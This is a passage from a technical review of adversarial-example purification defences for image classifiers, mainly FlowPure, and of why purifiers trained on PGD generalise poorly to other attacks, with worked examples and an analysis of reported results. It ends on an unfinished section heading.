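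Shen and colleagues also tested APE-GAN on six attacks that it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, error rates ranged from 19.2% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, to 46.9% for a version of Carlini-Wagner that changes as few pixels as possible. APE-GAN did better on DeepFool than on its own training attack. This may have more to do with DeepFool, whose images lie only just across the boundary, than with the purifier. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the victim classifiers differed from one attack to another, and the one used for Carlini-Wagner had an error rate of 20.2% before any attack.

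It is unclear how much the discriminator contributes, because Shen and colleagues compared APE-GAN with an undefended classifier and with adversarial training, but not with the same generator trained on pixel error alone. In principle, a discriminator addresses a different problem from the one Liao and colleagues found. It penalises outputs that don't look like clean photographs, but a faint residue of the attack can look natural and still mislead the classifier.

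### Flow matching

The U-net and APE-GAN correct the image in a single pass. FlowPure, by Collaert and colleagues, moves it towards its clean version in a series of small steps. At each step, a network takes the current image and a time t between 0 and 1, and returns a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each pixel value should change. The steps start with the attacked image at t = 0 and end with the purified image at t = 1. This kind of model is called a continuous normalizing flow.

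Training such a model used to be slow, because every update meant simulating the whole journey. Flow matching avoids the simulation by fixing the route in advance and teaching the network the velocity along it. Collaert and colleagues use a straight line from each attacked image to its clean original:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_adv + t · x_clean

The image at time t is a blend of the two. Along a straight line at constant speed the velocity is always the end point minus the starting point, so the loss is

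L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_t, t) − (x_clean − x_adv) ‖²

where v_θ is the network and E is an average over image pairs and over times drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the attacked image is the clean one plus a perturbation δ, both formulas can be simplified:

x_clean − x_adv = −δ

x_t = x_clean + (1 − t) · δ

The network's input is the clean photograph plus the perturbation scaled by 1 − t, and the target velocity is the negative of the full perturbation. At t = 0.9, the network must infer the full perturbation from an input that contains it at only a tenth of its strength.

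In each training round, Collaert and colleagues blend PGD examples with their clean originals at random times t and adjust the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to −δ.

The pseudocode in an earlier version of the paper reverses the subtraction in the target. With the update rule given there, a purifier trained on that target would double the perturbation instead of removing it.

At t = 0, FlowPure's task is nearly the same as that of Liao and colleagues' U-net, which estimated the perturbation in a fully attacked image so that it could be subtracted. However, FlowPure squares the errors and also trains on partly cleaned images. The extra training lets it correct an image repeatedly, basing each new correction on the result of the previous one.

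### One pixel, ten steps

To purify an image, FlowPure uses Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant over each short interval. With ten steps, each interval is 0.1 long and the update is

x ← x + 0.1 · v_θ(x, t)

Suppose an attack has raised a pixel's brightness from 120 to 128, so δ is 8 and the correct velocity is −8. A perfect network would predict −8 every time and lower the brightness by 0.8 at each step. A real network's predictions vary. The table compares the perfect case with a made-up example in which the network's early predictions are too small in magnitude.

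| Step | Time t | Pixel after step, perfect network | Predicted velocity, imperfect network | Pixel after step, imperfect network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 127.2 | −6.0 | 127.40 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 126.4 | −6.5 | 126.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 125.6 | −7.0 | 126.05 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 124.8 | −7.5 | 125.30 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 124.0 | −7.5 | 124.55 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 123.2 | −8.0 | 123.75 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 122.4 | −8.0 | 122.95 |
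| 8 | 0.7 | 121.6 | −8.0 | 122.15 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 120.8 | −7.5 | 121.40 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 120.0 | −7.0 | 120.70 |

The imperfect network ends less than one brightness level from the clean value. A single step of length 1, using its first prediction, would have ended at 122. For the perfect network, one step would have worked as well as ten. Repeated steps help only as far as the network's estimate improves along the way, and each step requires another pass through the network. Collaert and colleagues note that these passes take up most of the purification time, and that the user can trade speed against robustness by changing the step size.

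On a clean image the correct velocity is zero everywhere, as the training pairs with tiny budgets teach the network.

### FlowPure against its own training attack

The CIFAR-10 classifier's standard accuracy was 95.81% on its own and 96.00% with FlowPure in front of it. Collaert and colleagues suggest that the purifier may have raised accuracy by removing harmless noise from ordinary photographs or by acting as a mild regulariser. But the gain is 19 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the purifier did no measurable harm.

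This FlowPure model raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.04% to 92.23% on new photographs perturbed by preprocessor-blind PGD with a budget of 8/255, one of the attacks it was trained on. The model is deterministic, so its worst-of-N accuracy is the same.

CIFAR-100 was much harder. Accuracy was 80.75% on clean images and 52.90% under PGD, so the purifier failed on about a third of the attacked images that the classifier could have got right. With a hundred classes instead of ten, the boundaries between classes probably lie closer to each image, so leftover perturbation that would be harmless on CIFAR-10 can still change the label. A second FlowPure model, which Collaert and colleagues trained on Carlini-Wagner examples, scored 94.36% against that attack on CIFAR-10 and 75.51% on CIFAR-100. Carlini-Wagner perturbations are smaller, and removing part of one is often enough to restore the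 correct label.

FlowPure did well on CIFAR-10 with a loss that uses only pixels and no classifier features, although Liao and colleagues' experiments might have suggested that it would fail. There are several possible reasons. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, whereas Inception v3 takes about 268,000, so a small residue adds up over far fewer values. FlowPure also trained on about 19 million attacked images, counting each batch as new, while the HGD denoisers went through their 210,000 images at most 30 times. Finally, FlowPure can correct its own mistakes over ten steps. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

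Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FMVP* that the residue is still a problem for flow matching. An attacked video clip is so close to its clean original, they say, that a network can achieve a low pixel error while leaving much of the attack in place. They call this lazy learning. The arithmetic partly supports them, since under a budget of 8/255 a purifier that did nothing would have a mean squared error below 0.001 per value. But a small loss does not necessarily mean a weak training signal, because Adam, the optimiser that Collaert and colleagues use, rescales its updates to compensate for small gradients.

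Tang and colleagues respond by keeping a random 20% to 60% of the clip's values and replacing the rest with Gaussian noise before the flow begins. This breaks up the pattern of the attack, and the network has to fill in the gaps. They also add a second loss that compares the predicted and true velocities by spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine texture. They intend it to suppress fine-grained perturbation, but it gives fine-grained errors less weight than coarse ones, which seems a strange way to do so. On two collections of human-action videos, they report accuracy above 87% against PGD and better results than FlowPure. That supports their argument for video, where an attack can reinforce itself from frame to frame. FlowPure's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that laziness is a smaller problem on small still images.

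### Detecting attacks from the first velocity

FlowPure can also flag suspicious images. Collaert and colleagues take the velocity that the network predicts at t = 0, before any purification, and use its squared length as a detection score:

s(x) = ‖v_θ(x, 0)‖²

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the image as an attack. Collaert and colleagues say that attacked images score higher because they lie away from the region of natural images and so start moving faster. More directly, the network is trained to output −δ, so the score estimates the squared L2 size of the perturbation. An attack that moved all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255 would ideally score about 3, and a clean image would score 0. The purifier already computes this velocity for its first step, so detection adds almost no computation.

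Detectors are usually judged by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In preliminary tests with preprocessor-blind PGD, Collaert and colleagues found no overlap between the scores of attacked and clean images on either CIFAR dataset, and detection improved as the budget grew. FlowPure detected PGD better than BEYOND at every budget they tried. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of an image and checks whether a separate network gives them similar labels and features.

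The scores of Carlini-Wagner examples overlapped with those of clean images, and BEYOND was generally the better detector. A score that measures the size of the perturbation will naturally miss an attack that minimizes its perturbation. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with their video purifier, whose AUC was 0.98 for PGD and 0.79 for Carlini-Wagner.

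## Why a purifier fitted to one attack can fail on another

Training a purifier on PGD examples finds one of many rules that work on the images PGD produces, and these rules can treat other images very differently. Collaert and colleagues acknowledge that training on a particular attack may limit how well FlowPure generalises. The reason is the loss function. For squared error, a short calculation gives the ideal purifier, the one that training would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

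### The average correction

Fix a time t and a network input z. Several training pairs may lead to the same z, because different photographs with different perturbations can add up to the same pixel values. Let D = x_clean − x_adv be the displacement that the network should output. It varies from pair to pair, and m is its average over all the pairs that lead to z. If the network outputs v, its expected squared error at z is

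E[ ‖v − D‖² | z ] = ‖v − m‖² + E[ ‖D − m‖² | z ]

To get this, write v − D as (v − m) + (m − D) and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because m − D averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v equals m:

v*(z, t) = E[ x_clean − x_adv | x_t = z ]

The ideal output is therefore the average clean-minus-attacked displacement, given the input. Suppose an attacked pixel has a brightness of 124, and its clean value was 120 in three quarters of the matching training pairs and 128 in the rest. The correct displacement is −4 in the first group and +4 in the second, so the average over all the pairs is −2. An output of −2 has an expected squared error of 12, compared with 16 for an output of −4, so training pushes the purifier towards −2 even though that value is wrong for every pair. In a real image, the surrounding pixels usually narrow the possibilities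 considerably.

The average also depends on the attack. At t = 0, a clean photograph x counts towards it in proportion to

p(x) · p_PGD(z | x)

which is how common the photograph is, multiplied by how likely PGD is to turn it into z. A different attack changes the second factor, so it can change the best correction for exactly the same image. Liao and colleagues' pixel-guided denoiser minimised L1 error, which leads to the median correction for each pixel instead of the mean, but the median depends on the training attack in the same way.

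### How far the ideal purifier moves a pixel

FlowPure's PGD training examples differ from their clean originals by at most 0.05 in any pixel value. The ideal velocity is an average of such differences, so it also stays between −0.05 and 0.05. Each of the ten purification steps has a length of 0.1, so it changes a pixel value by at most 0.005, and all ten together change it by at most 0.05. Repeated steps can refine a correction, but they can't make it larger than the largest change in the training set.

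This limit applies only where training pairs exist, including at the partly cleaned images between steps. If no training pair leads to a given input, no term in the loss depends on the network's output there. Two networks could have the same training loss and make opposite corrections to such an input. Real networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a purifier may still make sensible corrections just outside its training data, but the loss does not guarantee this.

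A purifier can move an unfamiliar image a long way. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured this on adversarial images made to attack a purifier and classifier together. The attacked images were an average L1 distance of 7.51 from the clean originals, and the purified images were 18.68 from them. The purifier must therefore have moved the images by at least 11.17 on average, which is further than the attack did. That attack was built to exploit the purifier, so an ordinary unseen attack may not have as large an effect.

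### An average is not a worst case

Adversarial training minimises a different quantity. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write its goal as

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

where Δ contains every change within the budget, ℓ is the classification loss, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. For each image, only the most harmful change counts. If the classifier withstands a million perturbations of a photograph and fails on one, the loss for that photograph comes from the one failure.

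The purifier's loss weights each perturbation by how often PGD generates it, so rare perturbations have little weight and those PGD never generates have none. A purifier could therefore have a very low average error and still fail badly on some small perturbation of every photograph.

This comparison slightly favors adversarial training, which can't compute the true maximum and approximates it with an attack such as PGD. But its examples follow the classifier's current weaknesses, whereas a purifier's usual training examples are static, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the purifier handles some region of images badly, its training set won't gain more examples from that region.

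### Same length, different shape

An attack can produce images that the training set lacks by using a different norm. The table compares L-infinity perturbations with two kinds of L2-bounded perturbations.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR image | Largest change to one value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on all 3,072 values | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 on all 3,072 values | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over all values | 0.018 | 1 |
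| L2 budget of 1, concentrated on 100 values | 0.1 | 1 |

An attack with an L2 budget of 1 makes a shorter perturbation than those in many of FlowPure's training examples, so length alone should not be a problem. But the attack can change each of 100 values by 0.1, twice the largest change in the training examples. If the purifier's correction stayed within its usual range, at least 0.05 would remain on each of those values, leaving a perturbation with an L2 length of at least 0.5, half the original.

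Spreading the same budget evenly changes each value by only 0.018, well inside the training range. Real L2 attacks fall in between, depending on how unevenly the classifier's gradient is spread over the image. Even when every change is within the training range, the pattern is different, because L-infinity PGD makes changes of fairly uniform size and L2 PGD does not. A purifier that has learned to expect uniform sizes could remove too much in some places and too little in others.

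### A worked example with two values

A made-up example with two pixel values, which may be negative, shows how a purifier can fit PGD perfectly and still cause errors. The classifier computes the score x₁ + 3x₂ and outputs its sign, +1 or −1, as the class. All clean points have x₂ = 0. The clean point (0.5, 0) has a score of 0.5 and belongs to class +1. PGD can change each value by up to 0.3, and it lowers both by the full amount to reach (0.2, −0.3). The score is now 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the attack succeeds.

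Now put this linear purifier in front of the classifier:

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂, 0)

The purifier maps (0.2, −0.3) back to exactly (0.5, 0). It also recovers every other clean point exactly, in either class and with any budget, because PGD always changes both values by the same amount and subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the change. Since it also leaves clean points unchanged, its training error is zero.

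Suppose instead that something shifts the clean point to (0.2, 0.3), which is also within the budget. The bare classifier still labels the point correctly, and its score rises to 1.1. But the purifier maps the shifted point to (−0.1, 0), which the classifier wrongly labels −1.

That correction would have been right for PGD, because the only clean point that PGD can turn into (0.2, 0.3) is (−0.1, 0), which belongs to class −1. Training covers this input, and the purifier moves neither value by more than 0.3. It fails because its average correction is fitted to PGD, and PGD didn't produce this point.

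A preprocessor-blind attacker has no reason to submit (0.2, 0.3), since it doesn't fool the bare classifier. In this example, the full pipeline gives the right label for every allowed change to (0.5, 0) that does fool the bare classifier. With a third value, that is no longer true. Let the classifier be sign(x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃) and the clean point (0.5, 0, 0). PGD now produces (0.2, −0.3, −0.3), and this purifier restores the clean point exactly:

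g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ − x₂, 0, x₃ − x₂)

The purifier uses x₂ to estimate how far PGD has moved the other two values. An attack that lowers only x₃ produces (0.5, 0, −0.3), which has a score of −0.4, so the bare classifier misclassifies it. Because x₂ is still zero, the purifier changes nothing and the attack succeeds. The attack stays within the original budget and requires no knowledge of the purifier.

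The purifier (x₁ − x₂, 0, 0) also has zero error on the PGD examples, and it would have stopped this attack. Training on PGD alone gives no reason to choose one purifier over the other.

### Label leaking

In the two-value example, the sign of x₂ reveals the class of an attacked point, because PGD makes x₂ negative for class +1 and positive for class −1. Kurakin and colleagues found the same kind of clue in real images when they trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples. The attack made the images easier to classify, raising accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on images that FGSM had attacked with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

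This is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues warned about. They count a label as leaked if the classifier correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and instead targets the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones at the same budget.

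Removing the leak did not make the protection general. A network trained on the least-likely-class attack was 74.5% accurate against that attack at a budget of 8 levels. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same kind of attack in several smaller steps, accuracy was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of a network without adversarial training. The two attacks had the same norm, budget and goal, and differed only in the number and size of their steps.

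These were classifiers, which are trained directly to find the label. A purifier trained on pixel error benefits from a leaked label only if the label helps it predict the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues also saw no leaking with iterative attacks, and FlowPure trains on ten-step PGD. The obvious symptom of leaking is higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones, but FlowPure's accuracy is lower under PGD. Leaking is more of a concern for purifiers trained on one-step attacks, such as APE-GAN, or with a classification loss, such as Liao and colleagues' label-guided denoiser.

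### Catastrophic overfitting

A classifier trained on one attack can also lose all its resistance to a stronger one while it improves against the training attack. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255, then tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. They also trained a classifier on PGD for comparison.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
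|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The result with early stopping shows that the network was fairly robust for a while before it lost that robustness. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training images and badly on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the network here as overfitting to the weak attack. Around the thirteenth pass over the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, suddenly rose on test images as well as training images. Tests using only FGSM would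 therefore have missed the failure and shown an improvement.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the collapse. FGSM from the clean image changes every value by the full budget, so its examples all lie at the corners of the allowed region, and Wong and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to this restricted set. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) describes contrary evidence from an experiment in which networks trained on PGD examples moved to those same corners did not collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations shorter on average, and FGSM's straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that later work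 prevented the collapse with larger perturbations, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers agree more about what happens to the network. Its loss becomes so strongly curved around each image that a single FGSM step no longer finds the harmful direction. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), the network learns a spurious function that fits the FGSM examples but has undefined behaviour away from them. Early in training, the class scores for FGSM and PGD versions of an image were almost the same, but they quickly diverged after the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few FGSM steps start to lower the loss instead of raising it. Penalising the examples these steps produce prevented the collapse.

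Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse deliberately. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and trained classifiers with FGSM. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images did not collapse, but training on the modified images did when the pattern was about as strong as the attack's budget. A pattern of that strength was useful for classifying clean images but too weak to rely on under attack. Much weaker patterns had little effect, and much stronger ones were robust enough for the classifier to use on their own.

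With a pattern strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the network at first used both the pattern and the photograph. Around the eighth pass over the data it collapsed, and from then on relied on the pattern alone. A PGD-trained network used both throughout. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets a network reach high accuracy with easy features instead of learning robust ones that are harder to find. Their experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than the earlier observations because they changed the data and watched the result.

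A purifier trained against a fixed victim can't collapse in quite this way. In FGSM training, the attack targets the same network that is learning, so the network can lower its loss by changing so that the attack stops working. Updating a purifier changes neither the victim nor the PGD examples. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also note that adversarial training with enough attack steps does not collapse. But it is still risky to judge a purifier by its training attack, because a defence's accuracy can be high and rising on new images under that attack and still be zero under another attack with the same norm and budget.

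### Perturbations that reveal the class

Patterns in adversarial perturbations can be very easy to learn. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found this in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) while studying data poisoning, where someone adds faint perturbations to images so that networks trained on them learn nothing useful. They separated the perturbations from the images, labelled each with its image's class, and fitted simple models to them.

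| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, could classify most of the perturbations but only half of the photographs. These accuracies are on the training data, so they measure how easily a model can fit the patterns, not how well it would classify new ones. Yu and colleagues then made artificial perturbations that a linear model could separate. Networks trained on images with these perturbations learned the faint patterns and learned little from what the photographs showed.

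Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, explain where the pattern comes from. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a single gradient step changes the image in proportion to

r = −(1 − s) · y · ∇ₓf(x)

where f(x) is the network's score and s is the probability it gives to the correct class. The factor 1 − s is always positive. If the gradient ∇ₓf(x) points in roughly the same direction for every image, the perturbation points one way along that direction for one class and the opposite way for the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability in two-layer networks whose weights are random or close to random.

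Fully trained networks are further from the conditions of the proof, and the classes are harder to separate. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that linear models fitted the perturbations better than they fitted the original CIFAR-10 images. The number of PGD steps (5, 10 or 100) made little difference. A linear model fitted to perturbations of training images also worked to some extent on perturbations of test images. This complicates Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterative attacks are too varied to leak labels. PGD perturbations contain information about the class, although it may be harder to find when the photograph is also present.

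Zhou and colleagues apply this concern to purifiers, arguing that label leakage can make a defence overfit to particular perturbations and generalise poorly to unseen attacks. They generate their training examples from a network's internal features instead of its labels. They cite work on label leakage by Kurakin and colleagues, who experimented on classifiers.

A purifier would plausibly use such patterns. FlowPure receives no labels, but its training target is the perturbation itself, and a component shared by every attacked cat would be among the easiest parts to recognise and subtract. The shared component can't account for the whole perturbation, though, because Mądry and colleagues' restarts produced perturbations of the same image that had little in common. A pattern can be strong enough for a linear model to detect and still make up only a small part of each perturbation. A purifier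 probably has to learn much more than one pattern per class to restore images as well as FlowPure does on CIFAR-10, and some of what it learns beyond those patterns may help against other attacks.

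## Testing on attacks left out of training

Accuracy on new PGD images can't show what a purifier has learned, so attacks left out of training are a better test. In the tests below, the attacker is preprocessor-blind unless stated otherwise.

### Changing one thing at a time

The experimenter fixes the training attack and picks held-out attacks that each differ from it in only one respect, where possible. If an attack with a new norm, a new loss and a new search method defeats the purifier, the experimenter can't tell which of these differences mattered. For a purifier trained on L-infinity PGD, the list of held-out attacks might look like this.

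| What changes | Example of a test attack |
|---|---|
| Only the photographs | The training attack itself |
| Budget | PGD with a larger ε than any in training |
| Objective | PGD towards a chosen wrong class |
| Search method | Square Attack under L-infinity |
| Norm | PGD under L2 |
| Kind of change | Warping the image, sticking a patch on it, adding artificial snow |

The training attack is on the list as a control. If the purifier already does badly there, poor results elsewhere say little about transfer.

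Budgets are harder to match, because there is no exchange rate between an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, let alone a given density of artificial snow. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, get around this by measuring how well a specialist defence copes with each attack. For an attack A at size ε, they train classifiers on A itself at several sizes and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches, which they call ATA (adversarial training accuracy). They then score any other model against A at six sizes:

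UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

A UAR (unforeseen adversarial robustness) of 50 means the model is half as accurate as the specialists. The attack sizes considered range from one that a specialist handles almost as well as clean images to the point where the specialist's accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. The six sizes used are those in this range whose ATA values come closest to those of the L-infinity attack, so that a score of 50 against fog means roughly the same as one against L-infinity.

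The same method would work for purifiers, with a purifier trained on the held-out attack as the specialist. The results table also needs a row for the undefended victim's accuracy. If an attack fools the victim on only 30% of images, the full pipeline will be about 70% accurate even with a purifier that does nothing.

### FlowPure against PGD and Carlini-Wagner

Collaert and colleagues compared three FlowPure models, one each trained on PGD, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and random Gaussian noise, with four purifiers built on diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise and removes it, and GDMP does the same while steering the result towards the input image. LM moves the image towards one to which the diffusion model assigns a higher likelihood, and ADBM is a version of DiffPure with extra training on attacked images. In cells with two numbers, the first is average accuracy and the second is the share of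 images classified correctly in all ten submissions.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 CW | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.81 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 80.73 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FlowPure, PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 91.45 | 80.75 | 52.90 | 66.67 |
| FlowPure, CW | 95.96 | 87.33 | 94.36 | 80.84 | 28.67 | 75.51 |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 89.60 / 74.59 | 88.81 / 72.79 | 89.44 / 74.31 | 60.75 / 37.31 | 59.57 / 35.76 | 60.65 / 37.07 |
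| DiffPure | 89.99 / 73.69 | 89.10 / 72.25 | 89.82 / 73.76 | 61.65 / 37.71 | 60.03 / 35.23 | 60.78 / 36.90 |
| GDMP | 92.41 / 80.81 | 91.48 / 78.67 | 92.37 / 80.59 | 66.26 / 44.28 | 64.39 / 42.16 | 65.46 / 42.43 |
| LM | 82.94 / 65.03 | 67.61 / 44.86 | 78.70 / 56.20 | 45.56 / 23.23 | 26.89 / 10.98 | 39.98 / 17.99 |
| ADBM | 91.93 / 78.77 | 89.08 / 72.59 | 90.25 / 74.86 | 64.76 / 39.07 | 57.43 / 29.99 | 60.24 / 32.72 |

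On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained purifier does almost as well on CW, which was left out of its training, as on PGD. The CW-trained purifier loses more when tested on PGD but still reaches 87.33%. The difference between the two purifiers is much larger on CIFAR-100. The PGD-trained purifier scores 66.67% on CW, well above its 52.90% on PGD, while the CW-trained purifier scores only 28.67% on PGD.

The Gaussian model's average accuracy varies little across attacks, by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and about 1.2 on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy on clean images is much lower. Against PGD on CIFAR-100, its average accuracy of 59.57% is even higher than the PGD-trained model's. If the attacker can submit each image ten times, though, the Gaussian model's accuracy falls to 35.76%, while the PGD-trained model's stays at 52.90%. Training without attacks does not guarantee consistent accuracy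 across attacks, since LM loses about 15 points under PGD on CIFAR-10.

### FlowPure against the parts of AutoAttack

CW differs from L-infinity PGD in its norm, objective and search, so we can't tell from these results which of these differences a purifier can handle. Collaert and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time by testing AutoAttack's four component attacks, each under two norms. These are the PGD-trained purifier's CIFAR-10 accuracies.

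| Attack | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 92.07% | 16.40% |
| Targeted APGD | 81.79% | 10.00% |
| FAB | 94.58% | 91.84% |
| Square | 64.96% | 80.96% |

L-infinity APGD is PGD with a better step-size rule, and the purifier's accuracy against it is within 0.2 points of its accuracy against PGD. Accuracy drops by about 10 points when the attack aims at chosen wrong classes with a different loss. It drops by 27 points against Square Attack, which stays within the same norm but uses blocks of uniform colour that look nothing like PGD's fine-grained patterns. A purifier that had learned only what clean photographs look like should have removed these blocks about as well as PGD's patterns, so this one seems to depend partly on traces particular to gradient attacks.

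Accuracy falls much further when the norm changes to L2, to 16.40% against APGD and 10.00% against its targeted version. Some loss is unsurprising, since L2 attacks can change single values by more than any training example does. How bad these results are depends on the L2 budget, which Collaert and colleagues do not state. With the budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use on CIFAR-10, the purifier would fail on perturbations with less than a third of the L2 length of an L-infinity perturbation that uses its full 8/255 everywhere. With a budget of 3, the failure would be much less surprising.

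The comparison also has no row for the undefended victim, which makes the high scores harder to interpret than the low ones. At 16.40%, the attack must have fooled the victim on most images, unless the purifier itself caused the errors. At 80.96%, for Square Attack under L2, the purifier may have removed the perturbations, or the attack may have failed on many images even without the purifier.

The CW-trained purifier does better against L2 APGD, at about 52%. Its average is listed as 51.84% and its worst-of-ten figure as 51.48%, but the model is deterministic, so the two should match and the difference is probably a misprint. Collaert and colleagues describe this model as transferring better across norms than the PGD-trained one but worse to unseen attacks, apart from FAB. However, CW measures distance in L2, so this purifier was trained on that norm. They also find that purifiers based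 on Gaussian noise are generally more consistent across the eight tests than the deterministic models. They conclude that deterministic models may transfer to unseen attacks to some degree, without strong guarantees, which is a fair summary of the L-infinity results but too favorable for L2.

### The average and the worst case

The eight accuracies in the table average 66.6%. This average is appropriate if each attack is equally likely, but it is of very little use for predicting accuracy against an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

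Against such an attacker, an image counts as correct only if the pipeline classifies it correctly under every attack. If the accuracies against K attacks are a₁ to a_K, the share of images that survive all of them lies between two limits:

1 − [(1 − a₁) + … + (1 − a_K)] ≤ share surviving all attacks ≤ the smallest of a₁, …, a_K

The upper limit holds because an image classified correctly under every attack must be classified correctly under the most effective one. The lower limit is reached when no image is misclassified under more than one attack. If the formula gives a negative number, the lower limit is zero.

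The failure rates for the four L-infinity attacks are 7.93%, 18.21%, 5.42% and 35.04%, which add up to 66.60%. Between 33.40% and 64.96% of images are therefore classified correctly under all four, depending on how much the failures overlap. When the L2 attacks are included, the share is between zero and 10.00%, at best equal to random guessing among ten equally common classes. An attacker can exploit this by submitting one image from each attack, without knowing that a purifier exists.

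The eight accuracies don't show how far the failures overlap, so the experimenter has to record which images fail under each attack to replace these limits with an exact figure. If the purifier is randomised, an image should also have to be classified correctly every time each attack is resubmitted.

### Why PGD training seems to transfer to Carlini-Wagner

Collaert and colleagues suggest that PGD-trained purifiers work better against CW than CW-trained purifiers do against PGD because PGD's perturbations are larger and more spread out, so the purifier learns a more general correction. They argue that CW's perturbations are small and highly specialised, and that a purifier trained on them does poorly on broader ones.

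But CW may be an easier test than PGD, because its images lie just past the decision boundary, so a slight correction can bring them back. In that case, a purifier's success against CW is weak evidence of what it learned from PGD.

The AutoAttack tests help distinguish the two explanations. If PGD training produced a general correction, it should also help against other large, spread-out perturbations, including those of L2 APGD. But the PGD-trained purifier scores only 16.40% against L2 APGD, compared with about 52% for the CW-trained one. If attacks that seek the smallest change are easy to defend against, accuracy should be high against FAB under either norm, and it is, at 94.58% and 91.84%. The undefended classifier's accuracy against FAB isn't reported, so some of that accuracy may not be due to the purifier. This doubt doesn't apply to CW, which fooled the undefended classifier on every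 image.

Across seven purifiers and two datasets, CW was easier to defend against than PGD in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the PGD-trained model on CIFAR-10, where PGD was easier by less than a point. Even light Gaussian purification undoes most CW examples. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian FlowPure with noise of standard deviation 0.1 was 1.5 points less accurate on CW examples than on clean images, and 5.0 points less accurate on PGD examples. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 4.3 and 11.3 points.

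Collaert and colleagues' description of CW fits their test images better than their training images. For training, they draw the penalty weight between 0 and 2 and the confidence between 0 and 1, and they keep optimising after the attack has succeeded. The test uses a confidence of zero. The purifier therefore probably trained on larger and more varied perturbations than it was tested on.

When used as a detector, even the CW-trained model distinguishes PGD images from clean ones better than it distinguishes CW images from clean ones. This also suggests that the CW perturbations in the test are small.

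Still, the ease of CW can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100, the CW-trained purifier scores 75.51% on CW and the PGD-trained one 66.67%, so about nine points depend on having seen the attack. On PGD, the PGD-trained purifier leads by 24 points. Raising the test attack's confidence setting step by step, which pushes its images further past the boundary, would help separate the explanations. If the PGD-trained purifier's accuracy dropped quickly, most of its apparent transfer would have come from the weakness of the test attack.

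### CAFD, a denoiser trained on distorted features

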